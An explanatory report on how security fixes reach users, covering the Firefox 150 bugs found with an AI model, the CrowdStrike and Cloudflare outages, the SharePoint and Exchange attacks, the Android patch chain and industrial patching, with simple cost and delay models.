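Mozilla released Firefox 150 on 21 April 2026. Bobby Holley, its chief technology officer for Firefox, wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. The blog flyingpenguin objected that the official advisory didn't support this number. The advisory listed 41 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) and credited only three to Claude.

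flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* (2026) compares this with Firefox 148 in February, when Mozilla announced 22 vulnerabilities from an earlier Claude model and the advisory credited exactly 22. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggested that many of the 271 were probably minor.

Mozilla answered in May with *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), which explains that Mozilla groups flaws found by its own staff under a few shared CVE entries. Firefox 150 had three such entries, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in all. These included the 271 found with Mythos Preview. The others came from different models, manual inspection and automated tests that feed programs unusual input. The entries didn't credit Anthropic because Mozilla's staff had run the model. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity,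 80 as moderate and 11 as low, which contradicts SecurityWeek's guess.

This explains most of the gap between 271 and three, but flyingpenguin was right that the unit had changed. The 22 were catalogue entries and the 271 were individual bugs, so the two numbers don't show a twelvefold improvement. Mozilla bases a high rating on the kind of crash a bug causes, so the rating doesn't mean that the company has a working exploit, and an attacker usually needs to combine several bugs to take over a computer. Outsiders can't check most of the list yet because Mozilla keeps bug reports private for months after a fix. It published 12 early, including one for a 20-year-old bug and several for bugs that could help an attacker escape the restricted process in which Firefox runs a web page.

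Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

The total time that fixes spend waiting for a release grows with the number of fixes. At 25 fixes a month and an average wait of 7 days, the total is 175 days. At 423 fixes, it is 2,961 days. Weekly releases would halve that to about 1,480 days, which is still more than eight times the 2025 level. Each of those fixes could lead an attacker who reads the code to the flaw it corrects. Mozilla keeps the matching bug reports private until most users have updated, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), but Barth and colleagues showed that an attacker can often identify a security fix from the code change alone.

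Microsoft's monthly releases have grown as well. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counted 621 new CVEs in the release of 14 July 2026, plus about 480 in Chromium and Microsoft's Edge browser. The year's total had already passed that of every full year in the previous twenty. The count is uncertain here too, because some of the 621 were in online services that Microsoft had already repaired and required no action from customers. Attackers were known to be exploiting only two.

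Pureinfotech's *Microsoft says Windows 11 security updates will include more fixes* reports that Microsoft attributes the growth in fixes to its own use of AI to find flaws and is keeping the monthly schedule. Adobe now releases patches on two Tuesdays a month instead of one, which Zero Day Initiative welcomes as a way to make a huge batch more manageable.

A larger batch is also more likely to contain a bad fix. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important. A batch of 80 then has an 8% chance of containing at least one bad fix, and a batch of 621 has a 46% chance. Splitting the 621 into two equal batches doesn't reduce the number of bad fixes, but if one batch causes trouble, administrators can still install the other, and they have only half as many fixes to check for the cause.

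### Staged rollout and its price

A staged rollout sends an update to a small share of machines first and widens the share if nothing breaks. Take a million machines and a plan that reaches 1% on the first day, 10% after one day, 50% after two and everyone after three. If the update is sound, 9% of machines have waited one day longer than necessary, 40% two days and 50% three days. The average added delay is

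0.09 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.50 × 3 = 2.39 days

That comes to 2.39 million extra machine-days of exposure. If the update is faulty and the vendor notices on the first day, it breaks at most 10,000 machines instead of a million.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on the chance p that an update is badly faulty, the cost L of a broken machine, and the cost e of leaving one machine vulnerable for a day. If the first stage always reveals the fault, staging pays when

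0.99 × p × L > 2.39 × e

With a p of 1 in 1,000, staging an update is justified only if a broken machine costs at least about 2,400 times as much as a day of exposure. Suppose a successful attack costs ten times as much as a broken machine. If attackers compromise 1 in 100,000 unpatched machines a day, a broken machine costs 10,000 times as much as a day of exposure, and the vendor should stage the update. If they compromise 1 in 10,000 a day, the ratio falls to 1,000, and the vendor should send the fix to everyone at once. A vendor can therefore be right to stage routine updates but release a zero-day fix immediately to everyone. These figures are invented, and real vendors rarely know any of them well.

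Shortening each rollout stage from one day to one hour cuts the average delay to 2.39 hours. Stages this short work for a fault that crashes machines immediately and shows up in automatic reports, but not for one that corrupts a file people open once a week.

The first group also has to be large and varied enough to reveal the problem. If a fault affects 1 machine in 1,000, a group of 3,000 will contain no affected machine about 5% of the time. If it affects 1 in 10,000, even a group of 10,000 will contain none 37% of the time. These figures assume a random sample. A vendor's own employees' computers aren't one, so a vendor that starts with them may miss a fault that appears only with an old printer.

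Large organisations often stage updates themselves by dividing their computers into deployment rings, groups that receive an update one after another. Microsoft now encourages businesses to use rings to test patches quickly instead of postponing them for weeks. A customer's delay can still add to the vendor's. If a company starts its own three-day test after a vendor's three-day rollout, the update may not reach its last machines until six days after release.

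### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it has access to almost everything but where a serious error crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor's code in stages, starting with its own computers. It separately distributes Rapid Response Content, a set of rules for recognising new kinds of attack, in small configuration files, and in July 2024 it did not stage the release of these files.

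CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mistake in sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024. This version added a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The new type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first rules used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read the missing input.

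On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules of this type, one of which required a specific value for the 21st input. Its checking program, the Content Validator, approved them because it relied on the same definition, which specified 21 inputs. When a sensor applied that rule to a list of only 20 inputs, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the faulty CrowdStrike file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the disruption was far larger than the percentage suggests because many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

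CrowdStrike withdrew the file just over an hour after releasing it, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair those that had crashed. Someone had to apply the workaround to each crashed computer by hand unless the organisation could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) put the number of Windows sensors online at more than 97% of the usual level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the release.

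If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines first and withdrawn it after the same 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike might have taken longer to notice the fault with fewer customers complaining, but crashed machines stop contacting its servers, so a drop in contact from the first group should have been easy to detect automatically. Releasing the file in one-hour stages would have delayed the new rules by a few hours.

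The company's analysis lists six weaknesses and the changes it made in response.

| Weakness | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's build tools didn't compare the number of inputs in the definition with the number in the code | The tools now make this comparison | In use from 27 July |
| The sensor didn't check that a value existed before reading it | Engineers added the check and supplied the missing 21st input | Check written 25 July; general release planned by 9 August |
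| Automated tests used a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests now try a specific value in every field | By 6 August |
| The Content Validator expected 21 inputs | It will compare rules with the inputs the sensor really supplies | Planned by 19 August |
| CrowdStrike ran its stress test on the new type with only one test rule | It now tests every new rule before release | By 6 August |
| New rules went out without stages | They now go to successive groups, with time to measure the effect on each | By 6 August |

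Several of these safeguards would have prevented the crash on their own. A check inside the sensor would have stopped it whatever the file contained, and a test with a specific 21st value would have exposed the mistake in February. Staging is the only one of the six that doesn't require engineers to anticipate the kind of fault. This analysis is CrowdStrike's own, though the company hired two outside security firms to review the code and its quality assurance process.

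CrowdStrike also gave customers control over when and where they receive new rules. A hospital can now let other organisations try them first, but its software will then detect new attacks later. CrowdStrike had to accept a similar delay after the crash, when it stopped sending out the configuration files. According to CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024), it planned to resume only on 7 August, nearly three weeks after the crash.

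## Fixes made on the vendor's own servers

People who use an online service don't have to install its updates, because the software runs on the vendor's servers. A photo website, for example, might open customers' pictures with the same faulty code as a photo viewer. Once the vendor replaces that code on its servers, the next picture anyone uploads goes through the corrected version. This kind of repair is called a server-side fix.

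### The stages that remain

The laptop owner with the photo viewer spent 18 of her 47 days waiting for the monthly release, the download and her own restart. A website with the same flaw would have needed only the 19 days of detection and 10 of repair, plus a short rollout. The difference is larger when averaged across all users. With the slow installation rate that Lohn and Jackson used, the average copy of the viewer was vulnerable for 183 days, while the website would have been vulnerable for about 29, or 84% less. Detection takes up two-thirds of those 29 days, compared with a tenth of the 183, so a vendor that hosts its software gains most from finding flaws sooner.

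Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) describes how the company handles a flaw in its own services. Its staff or outside researchers report the problem, and a security team assesses it. Engineers then look for the root cause and variants of the same mistake, and test the fix for compatibility and for damage to data. They deploy it as soon as it passes, without waiting for the monthly release.

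A large service runs on thousands of servers, so the vendor still has to replace many copies of the software. Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, has data centres in hundreds of cities. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that new software first handles employees' traffic and then a growing share of customers' traffic, starting with customers on the free plan. Each team decides beforehand which measurements will count as a failure, and if one occurs, the deployment system automatically restores the previous version. Cloudflare releases software this way several times a day.

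Some hosted products also have parts on customers' devices. SecurityWeek reports that a flaw in the web server behind Dynamics 365 Sales, a Microsoft product for salespeople, also affected its phone apps. In its advisory, Microsoft didn't rule out that users would have to update the apps.

### SharePoint in July 2025

Microsoft sells some products in both hosted and self-hosted form. Organisations that use SharePoint to store and share documents, for example, can run SharePoint Server on their own machines or rent SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs.

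Microsoft published SharePoint patches on 8 July 2025, according to *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that attackers may have started trying to exploit two of the flaws a day earlier. The patches only partly fixed the problem, and attackers soon had a related exploit that got round them. Palo Alto Networks' *Active Exploitation of Microsoft SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) puts the first recorded attempts to use it on 17 July. On 18 July one group began using the flaws to install ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment. The security company Eye scanned more than 8,000 SharePoint servers and found dozens that attackers had broken into on 18 and 19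 July, according to Neowin's *Hackers actively exploiting unpatched Microsoft SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770*.

Microsoft warned customers on 19 July. In the first version of its notice, preserved in GCVE's *Microsoft Sharepoint* (2025), it said that no patch was available. SharePoint 2016 was the last supported version to get a patch, on 21 July, according to the revision history in Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025). That was four days after the first recorded attack and two days after disclosure.

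Customers still had to install the patch themselves and replace their machine keys, the secret keys that SharePoint uses to check data coming back from browsers. Attackers had been stealing these keys, and a stolen key still works after the server is patched. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, found that at least two groups had exploited the flaw before the patches and that three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

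Microsoft said throughout that SharePoint Online was "not impacted". SMU (2025), a university that uses the hosted version, told its staff and students that they could relax and credited Microsoft's "always-updated cloud". But Microsoft gave no reason in its two notices. The hosted service may never have contained the flaw, other defences may have blocked the attack, or Microsoft may have repaired it there first. Only the last would be evidence that hosting made the repair faster. Hosted customers did, however, avoid having to install a patch and replace keys, which everyone else had to do urgently, starting on a weekend.

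### Exchange in 2021

An earlier attack on Exchange, Microsoft's email software, followed a similar course. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft (2021) disclosed four zero-days in Exchange Server and released patches for them the same day. It said Exchange Online was not affected, again without giving a reason. Help Net Security's *Exchange Servers targeted via zero-day exploits, have yours been hit?* (2021) reports that the security company Volexity believed the attacks had been going on for nearly two months by then. Faster patching couldn't have shortened those two months. A hosting company might have noticed the attacks sooner because it can watch all its servers at once, but this case provides no evidence either way.

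The Exchange attacks are useful here mainly because Microsoft counted the vulnerable servers as customers patched them. Security Affairs quotes Microsoft's estimate of nearly 400,000 Exchange servers on 1 March and a little over 100,000 still vulnerable on 9 March. If nearly all of them were vulnerable at first, the number of vulnerable servers halved about every 3.5 days in the first week. The table compares the later counts, from The Record's *Microsoft*, with those expected at that rate.

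| Date | Servers still vulnerable | Prediction from the first week's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Just over 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 12 March | 82,000 | 55,000 |
| About two weeks after release | 69,500 | 25,000 |
| About three weeks after release | 30,000 | 6,000 |

Patching in the first week was as fast as Chrome's silent updates in 2009, even though administrators had to install these patches by hand. Heavy publicity probably helped. Microsoft also published patches for older versions on 11 March and a one-click protection tool on 15 March. Even so, patching slowed in the usual way, and the last count of safe servers includes those with only temporary protection.

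By 5 March, several groups besides the original one were attacking servers that the slower half of customers had not yet patched. Judging by the first week's pace of patching, about 220,000 servers were still vulnerable that day. Patching also didn't remove intruders who were already inside. The original attackers had left web shells, small hidden pages that let them control a server from outside, and customers had to search for these separately.

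### Filtering attacks in front of unpatched software

A provider can sometimes protect software that it doesn't run. Many websites send their traffic through a company such as Cloudflare, whose servers receive each visitor's request and pass it on. Cloudflare's web application firewall compares requests with rules describing known attacks and blocks those that match. When Cloudflare adds a rule, every customer whose traffic goes through the firewall gets the protection, including those who haven't patched their own software.

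In December 2025 Cloudflare and other providers used such filters against a vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. React Server Components let part of a site's program run on the server, which must decode the data that browsers send. The decoding was unsafe, so an attacker could run commands on the server by sending one malicious request, without logging in. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

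*Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (React, 2025) gives a timeline for the flaw. Security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported it on 29 November. Researchers at Meta confirmed it the next day, and by 1 December the developers had a fix and had begun working privately with hosting companies. They published the fix and disclosed the flaw on 3 December.

Cloudflare switched on its filter before the disclosure, at 17:00 GMT on 2 December, for both free and paying customers, and set it to block matching requests by default (Cloudflare, 2025). The rule's first description mentioned only a general type of attack. Naming React that early could have told attackers where to look. After the disclosure, Cloudflare changed the description to name React and left the detection method as it was, according to its *WAF Release* (2025). Fastly also released a filter on 2 December. Its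 *CVE-2025-55182 virtual patch enabled by default* (2025) records that the filter later began blocking by default for all the company's firewall customers, who can turn it off.

The head start was valuable because attacks began so soon. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (2025) reports attempts to exploit the flaw within hours of disclosure. Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that a working exploit was circulating publicly about 30 hours after disclosure. If half of the remaining vulnerable websites had been patched every 4 days, about 80% would still have been vulnerable at that point.

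A filter reduces the number of attacks that get through, but the flaw isn't corrected until the software is updated. An attacker may find a form of the request that the filter doesn't recognise, or a route to the server that avoids the provider. The React developers told website owners to update immediately and not to depend on the filters. Cloudflare also told its customers to update immediately.

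Many owners then had to update again. *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (React, 2025), published on 11 December, announced two more vulnerabilities, which researchers had found while trying to break the first patches. The patched versions contained both, though neither let an attacker run commands. Fastly added a filter for the vulnerability that exposed source code, which protected its customers while they installed the second update.

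### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare took down part of its own network while improving its React filter. The firewall examined only the first 128 kilobytes of data in each request, although many React sites accept up to a megabyte, so an attacker could have tried to hide malicious data past that point. Cloudflare (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* that its engineers began raising the limit to a megabyte through the normal staged rollout. During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing new rules couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they decided to turn it off.

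They made that second change through a different system, which sent settings to every server within seconds rather than in stages. To disable the tool, they used a killswitch, a control for quickly turning off a misbehaving rule. This rule worked by running another set of rules, and nobody had used the killswitch on that kind of rule before. Cloudflare's older server software skipped the rule correctly, but then failed when it tried to read results that didn't exist because the rule hadn't run. The mistake had been in the code for years.

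Cloudflare's change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automatic alerts went off at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later. For about 25 minutes, nearly every request to the affected websites returned an error. Those sites used both the older software and Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules, and they account for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.

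If the change had gone to a random 1% of the servers first, about 0.3% of traffic would have failed. The automatic alerts would probably still have worked, since almost every affected request on those servers would have returned an error. Staging would also have added almost no security risk, because turning off an internal testing tool wasn't urgent. Even the original React filter could have gone out over a few hours and still been in place before the disclosure.

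Cloudflare already knew about this weakness. On 18 November, another setting sent to all its servers at once had caused an outage of about two hours and ten minutes. The company had then promised to roll out settings in stages but hadn't finished the work. In both outages, its own security controls also slowed the repair by keeping staff from the tools they needed.

Cloudflare recovered far more quickly than the victims of the CrowdStrike failure, when people had to repair many crashed computers by hand. Cloudflare still controlled its servers, so reversing the change restored all of them within a minute. An operator that can send a faulty change to everyone in seconds can often reverse it just as quickly, unless the change locks the operator out or destroys data.

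In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. Most of its changes to settings now go out in stages, with automatic checks and reversal. If a server receives a settings file that it can't read, it keeps using the last one that worked. Updates can still be frequent under this system. In a single week, Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of one system, each beginning with free customers. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on 20 February to part of the same safety programme, a faulty attempt to automate the removal of customers' internet addresses.

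### What customers can't see or refuse

The owner of a Windows computer can pause an update, and a company with its own SharePoint servers can test a patch before installing it. Customers of a hosted service can do neither. They can't keep the old version if a fix breaks something they rely on, and they usually can't examine the code to check that the fix works. Starting a rollout with free customers protects paying ones, but the free customers haven't agreed to be the test group. AI developers have the same control over hosted models and can withdraw a model from all users at once.

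Hosted customers may not learn that a flaw existed. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges that cloud companies used to say nothing about flaws they had repaired unless customers had to act. The CVE catalogue's rules encouraged this. A rule added in 2019 allowed an entry for a cloud flaw if customers or other companies had to act on it.

Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft* reports that Amit Yoran, as chief executive of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of "silently" patching flaws that Tenable had found in its Azure cloud service. He said anyone using the affected service could have exploited the flaws and that Microsoft had played down the risk.

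In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would publish a CVE for every critical vulnerability in its cloud services, even if customers had nothing to install. The CVE catalogue's rules had changed by then, and under the current rules a company should publish an entry if a flaw could cause significant harm or if others need to act. Microsoft marks its cloud entries so that administrators can filter them out of their list of patches to install.

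In May 2026 Microsoft published eight more such entries, nine days after its monthly release, according to Security Point Break (2026). All eight flaws already had fixes, and there were no reports that anyone had exploited them.

The policy still leaves gaps, because Microsoft promised entries only for critical flaws and the catalogue's rule is a recommendation, so other companies can stay silent. A customer who reads an entry after the repair also needs to know how long the flaw was open and whether anyone used it to reach their data, but usually only the vendor has the records to answer that. Outsiders could measure how slowly people updated Chrome or Exchange because they could see which machines still ran old versions. With a hosted service, they largely have to accept the vendor's account of how long a correction took.

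## Phones, embedded devices and industrial equipment that are patched late or never

A cloud provider can repair its own service alone, but the maker of a phone or factory controller usually can't, because several companies wrote the software inside it. A fix from one of them has to pass through the others, and then the owner has to install it. Some fixes take more than a year to reach devices, and many devices never receive them.

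### Delays in a chain of firms

A patch for a doorbell camera may have to pass through several companies before it reaches the device. In this example, a small company wrote the code that handles the camera's network traffic, a chip maker included that code in the software it supplies with its processor, and the camera maker built its product on that software. A telephone company sells the camera under its own name and runs the update service. When the small company patches its code, the chip maker has to add the patch to every version of its software that it still supports. The camera maker has to combine the patch with its own changes and test the result on each model. Then the telephone company has to approve the update, and the camera's owner has to let it install. Engineers call the firms nearer the original code upstream and those nearer the customer downstream.

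If each firm waits for the one before it, the total delay is the sum of the delays at each link:

D = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Release schedules alone can make this sum large. A finished fix waits half a release cycle on average, so four firms with unrelated monthly schedules add about 60 days even if their engineers do their work instantly. If one of the firms releases quarterly instead, the total rises to about 90 days.

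The average delays at each link in the update chain add up to the average total delay, but medians don't add up this way, and most studies report medians. Suppose three links have independent, exponentially distributed delays that average 30 days each. The median delay at each link is 20.8 days, and the three medians add up to about 62 days. The median total delay is about 80 days, because one slow link is enough to make a fix late.

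Chains also lose fixes. If four firms each pass on 90% of the fixes they receive, only 66% reach the device.

### From Linux to an Android phone

Linux developers usually fix a flaw in the newest version of the kernel first and then copy the fix into older versions that they maintain for several years. Google takes those long-term versions and adds what phones need. Chip makers such as Qualcomm adapt Google's kernel to their processors, and phone makers adapt the chip maker's kernel to each model.

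*An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured the delay at each link. The study covered more than 600 kernels, including those of over 20 phone models. Many phone makers publish only the finished firmware (the software built into a device), so the researchers developed a tool that recognises a patch in compiled code. The table gives their results for flaws that originated in Linux.

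| Link | Delay |
|---|---|
| Newest Linux to long-term Linux | 5–25% of fixes took 100 days or more, depending on the version, and one took 954 days |
| Long-term Linux to Google's Android kernel | More than half arrived on the same day or earlier |
| Google's kernel to Qualcomm's main kernel | Slower overall, though 5–20% of fixes reached Qualcomm first |
| Qualcomm's main kernel to its kernels for particular chips | About 80% took 100 days or more for kernel version 4.4, and 60 days or more for version 4.9 |
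| Whole chain, from first fix to phone | More than half took 200 days or more, and 10–30% took over a year |

One of the slowest steps was moving fixes between two of Qualcomm's own kernels. Fixes for flaws in Qualcomm's own code moved quickly, though. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the company's engineers had analysed those flaws themselves and knew they mattered for security.

Downstream firms often don't know that a Linux fix corrects a security flaw, because Linux developers treat security flaws like other bugs and usually don't label the fixes. A firm can take every upstream change, which brings in the security fixes without anyone having to identify them, but the changes may conflict with its own code. It can instead copy individual fixes, but only if someone knows which ones to copy. Fixes for flaws that Google later rated high or critical took longer to reach the long-term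 versions of Linux than fixes for flaws rated moderate.

For example, Linux developers fixed a serious flaw, CVE-2019-2215, on 1 February 2018. Google copied the fix into one of its Android kernels five days later, apparently without realising how serious the flaw was. In March, Qualcomm's kernel for Android 9 received the fix along with other routine changes, but its Android 8 kernel for the same chip never did. Samsung's Galaxy S8 therefore stayed vulnerable until it moved to Android 9, and other phones with that chip that stayed on Android 8 remained vulnerable. Google's security researchers alerted its Android team in September 2019, and the public warning followed in October, 20 months after the first fix. The early fix hadn't helped those phones because each firm still had to discover that it needed it.

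How soon a phone received fixes also depended on its brand and price. Among eight expensive phones from 2017, Google's and Sony's received fixes soonest, and those from Xiaomi, Oppo and LG were the slowest. (One of the researchers worked at Google.) Xiaomi's cheap Redmi 4 stopped receiving security fixes in early 2018, less than a year after its release, but it received new firmware until March 2019, so its owner would still have seen updates arriving.

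### Pixel phones in 2026

Google designs the Pixel phones, their main chips and Android itself, so a Pixel's update chain is about as short as an Android phone's can be. *Aftershock* measured how long fixes for 17 Linux flaws took to reach Pixel phones. The researchers had already confirmed that an ordinary app could exploit each flaw.

Fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach Google's kernel branches, the separately maintained copies on which phone kernels are based. They took a median of 181 days to reach the firmware of the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10, about twelve times the 15-day patch gap that Google reported for Chrome in 2023.

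Both medians count only the cases in which a fix arrived. For the others, only a minimum delay is known. Including those cases raises the median for the kernel branches to at least 71.4 days. The Pixel figure comes from eight pairings of a flaw with a phone model, six of them on the Pixel 9. Another nine pairings had no fix when the study ended, and half of those had been open for at least 154 days. The evidence for a delay of several months is good, but a few more cases could easily change the figure of 181 days.

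Most of the delay came after the fix was in Google's own code. Each Pixel uses a dated branch of the kernel, such as the one for April 2026, and Google adds only selected fixes to these branches. For one flaw, a repaired branch was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still using an older one on 15 September. By then the phone had received three firmware releases, two of which updated the kernel without fixing the flaw, so an owner who installed every release on the first day would still have been vulnerable. In four of the eight repaired cases, the fix arrived only because Google moved the phone to another branch.

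Fixes for widely publicised flaws took a median of 96 days to reach a Pixel once a suitable repaired kernel existed, compared with 161 days for the others. This compares only three cases with five, so the difference could be chance, but it fits the earlier finding that fixes arrive sooner when people know what they are for. Only 3 of the 17 flaws had appeared in Google's Android security bulletins.

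### What Treble and Mainline changed

Google has tried to shorten the chain by changing how Android is built. A phone maker used to need new hardware code from its chip maker before it could move to a new version of Android. Project Treble, introduced with Android 8 in 2017, put a stable interface between Android's general code and the hardware-specific code. A phone maker can now update the general code without replacing the hardware-specific code, according to *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021).

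Ghuloum and Ben Ari (2019), in *Fresher OS with Projects Treble and Mainline*, report that phones moved to Android 9 at 2.5 times the rate for Android 8, and that 84% more devices received security updates in the last quarter of 2018 than a year earlier. These are Google's own figures. Google was also working more closely with manufacturers during that time, so Treble may explain only part of the improvement.

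Treble shortened one step in the update process, whereas Project Mainline bypasses the manufacturers for some parts of the system. Since Android 10 in 2019, Google has been able to update these parts through its Play store, much as it updates apps. A new kind of package loads early enough during startup to replace components that an ordinary app couldn't. The first components updated this way included the code that handles audio and video, which had accounted for nearly 40% of recently patched vulnerabilities.

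*Accelerating Android Updates* (Hsu, VerWeyst and colleagues, 2020) reports that by July 2020 Mainline covered 21 components, and one deployment had sent security fixes directly to 285 million devices. That year Google also used the Play store to add a Covid-19 contact-tracing system to more than 2 billion devices in four weeks. Android 10, which went through the manufacturers, took five months to reach 100 million devices. An entire operating system is much harder to test and install than one extra service, but few manufacturers could have delivered even a small change in four weeks.

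Mainline can't repair the kernel or the hardware drivers, because the components it updates sit above the Treble interface. Google began to standardise the kernel in 2020, giving all phones the same core and moving the chip makers' code into separate modules. Google can then repair the core once, but the phone maker still has to put the repaired core into firmware and send it out. The Pixels with the 181-day median already use this design.

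Google also made updates less disruptive to install. The older method left the phone unusable while it applied an update, and the newer one needs only a restart.

### From monthly to quarterly bulletins

Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025) explains that Google cannot send a complete security update to all Android phones. Instead it gives manufacturers and chip makers the patches privately and publishes a bulletin later. Until 2025 it did this every month, with about 30 days' notice. Many manufacturers couldn't keep up across all their models, and in some regions they also needed approval from mobile operators. Their cheaper phones often got patches only every two or three months.

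Since July 2025, Android's monthly security bulletins have contained only urgent fixes, such as those for flaws under attack. The rest come in March, June, September and December, according to Android Enterprise Community's *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025). The July 2025 bulletin was empty, August's had six fixes and September's had 119. The pattern has continued in 2026, with 180 fixes in September and 25 in October (窓の杜, *2026年10月のAndroidセキュリティ情報が公開*, 2026).

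A fix that isn't urgent now waits about 46 days on average for the next bulletin instead of 15. Manufacturers may ship it before then, and one that used to skip most monthly updates may manage four a year, so owners of cheap phones could still benefit. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, object to the longer private notice. Tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies can see the private bulletins, and a leak would now give attackers months to use the information. Android Authority calls this risk hypothetical. Secrecy offers little protection for flaws that come from Linux, since the fix is already public.

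### Phones that outlive their support

In May 2019, 42.1% of Android users, or about a billion devices, had a version that no longer received security updates, according to *Data Security on Mobile Devices*. The share was the same in December 2025, according to Kenh14's *Google cảnh báo 1 tỷ người dùng Android đang gặp rủi ro*, a Vietnamese news report on Google's figures. The exact match is probably a coincidence, but Treble and Mainline haven't removed the problem. They may have made it less serious, because Google can keep updating Mainline components on a phone after its manufacturer stops issuing updates.

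A simple model shows why the share is so stubborn. If sales are steady and people use each phone for L years, of which the maker supports it for s years, the unsupported share of phones in use is

1 − s/L

A phone used for seven years but supported for four is unsupported for 43% of that time. Releasing patches faster doesn't change this share, which falls only if makers support phones for longer or owners replace them sooner.

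### Devices with no way to update

An embedded device is a computer built into another product, such as a router, a camera or a thermostat. Many cheap ones never update themselves. The owner may have to download a file from the maker's website and install it by hand, and some makers provide no updates at all. The maker earns its money when it sells the device, so every later patch is a cost. Some makers go out of business, and a shop that sells a camera under its own brand may not know who wrote the software in it. If a device can't update itself, its maker can't change the copies it has already sold, just as an AI developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

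Mirai, a malicious program that began spreading in August 2016, searched the internet for cameras, routers and video recorders and tried to log in to them with 62 pairs of factory usernames and passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reports that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. On 21 October 2016, such an attack hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites' addresses, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach.

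Restarting an infected device removed Mirai, which ran only in memory. But the password stayed the same, so the device could be infected again within minutes. On some cameras the maker had built the password into the firmware, so the owner couldn't change it through the normal settings. Xiongmai, a Chinese company whose parts were in many of the cameras, announced a recall of some models in the United States. A recall works only if owners hear about it and recognise their camera, which may carry another company's name. Owners also had little reason to check, since their cameras still worked and the attacks were hurting someone else.

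### Why factories and power stations wait

Operational technology means the computers that run physical processes in power stations, factories, water plants and similar sites. Their owners usually know what a patch is for and have engineers who could install it, but they often choose not to, at least for a while.

Industrial equipment can run for decades, much longer than the support period of the operating system that came with it. Many processes also stop only for planned maintenance. A finished patch waits six months on average if the plant stops once a year, and a year if it stops every two years. Testing adds to this delay. The equipment vendor may have to approve the patch first, because it guarantees its control software only with the versions it has tested. If a safety assessor has certified a configuration, changing the software can mean repeating part of the assessment.

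Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, cite earlier studies that attribute slow industrial patching to rare maintenance periods, the need for vendor approval and the variety of equipment. They say the standard US guide, SP 800-82 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats fixing flaws as a balance between security, safety and keeping the plant running. The guide recommends several layers of protection and controlled changes rather than the quick patch and restart common in offices.

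### The operators' case for not patching

An operator can be right to leave a known flaw in place. Suppose stopping a plant to install a patch costs €500,000, and the patch has a 1% chance of causing a €5 million failure. Patching now has an expected cost of €550,000. The operator could instead wait six months for the planned stop, when engineers can test the patch without losing production. If a successful attack would cost €20 million, waiting is cheaper as long as the chance of one in those six months is below 2.75%. If the operator can also block nine out of ten attacks at the network, waiting is cheaper as long as the chance without blocking is below 27.5%.

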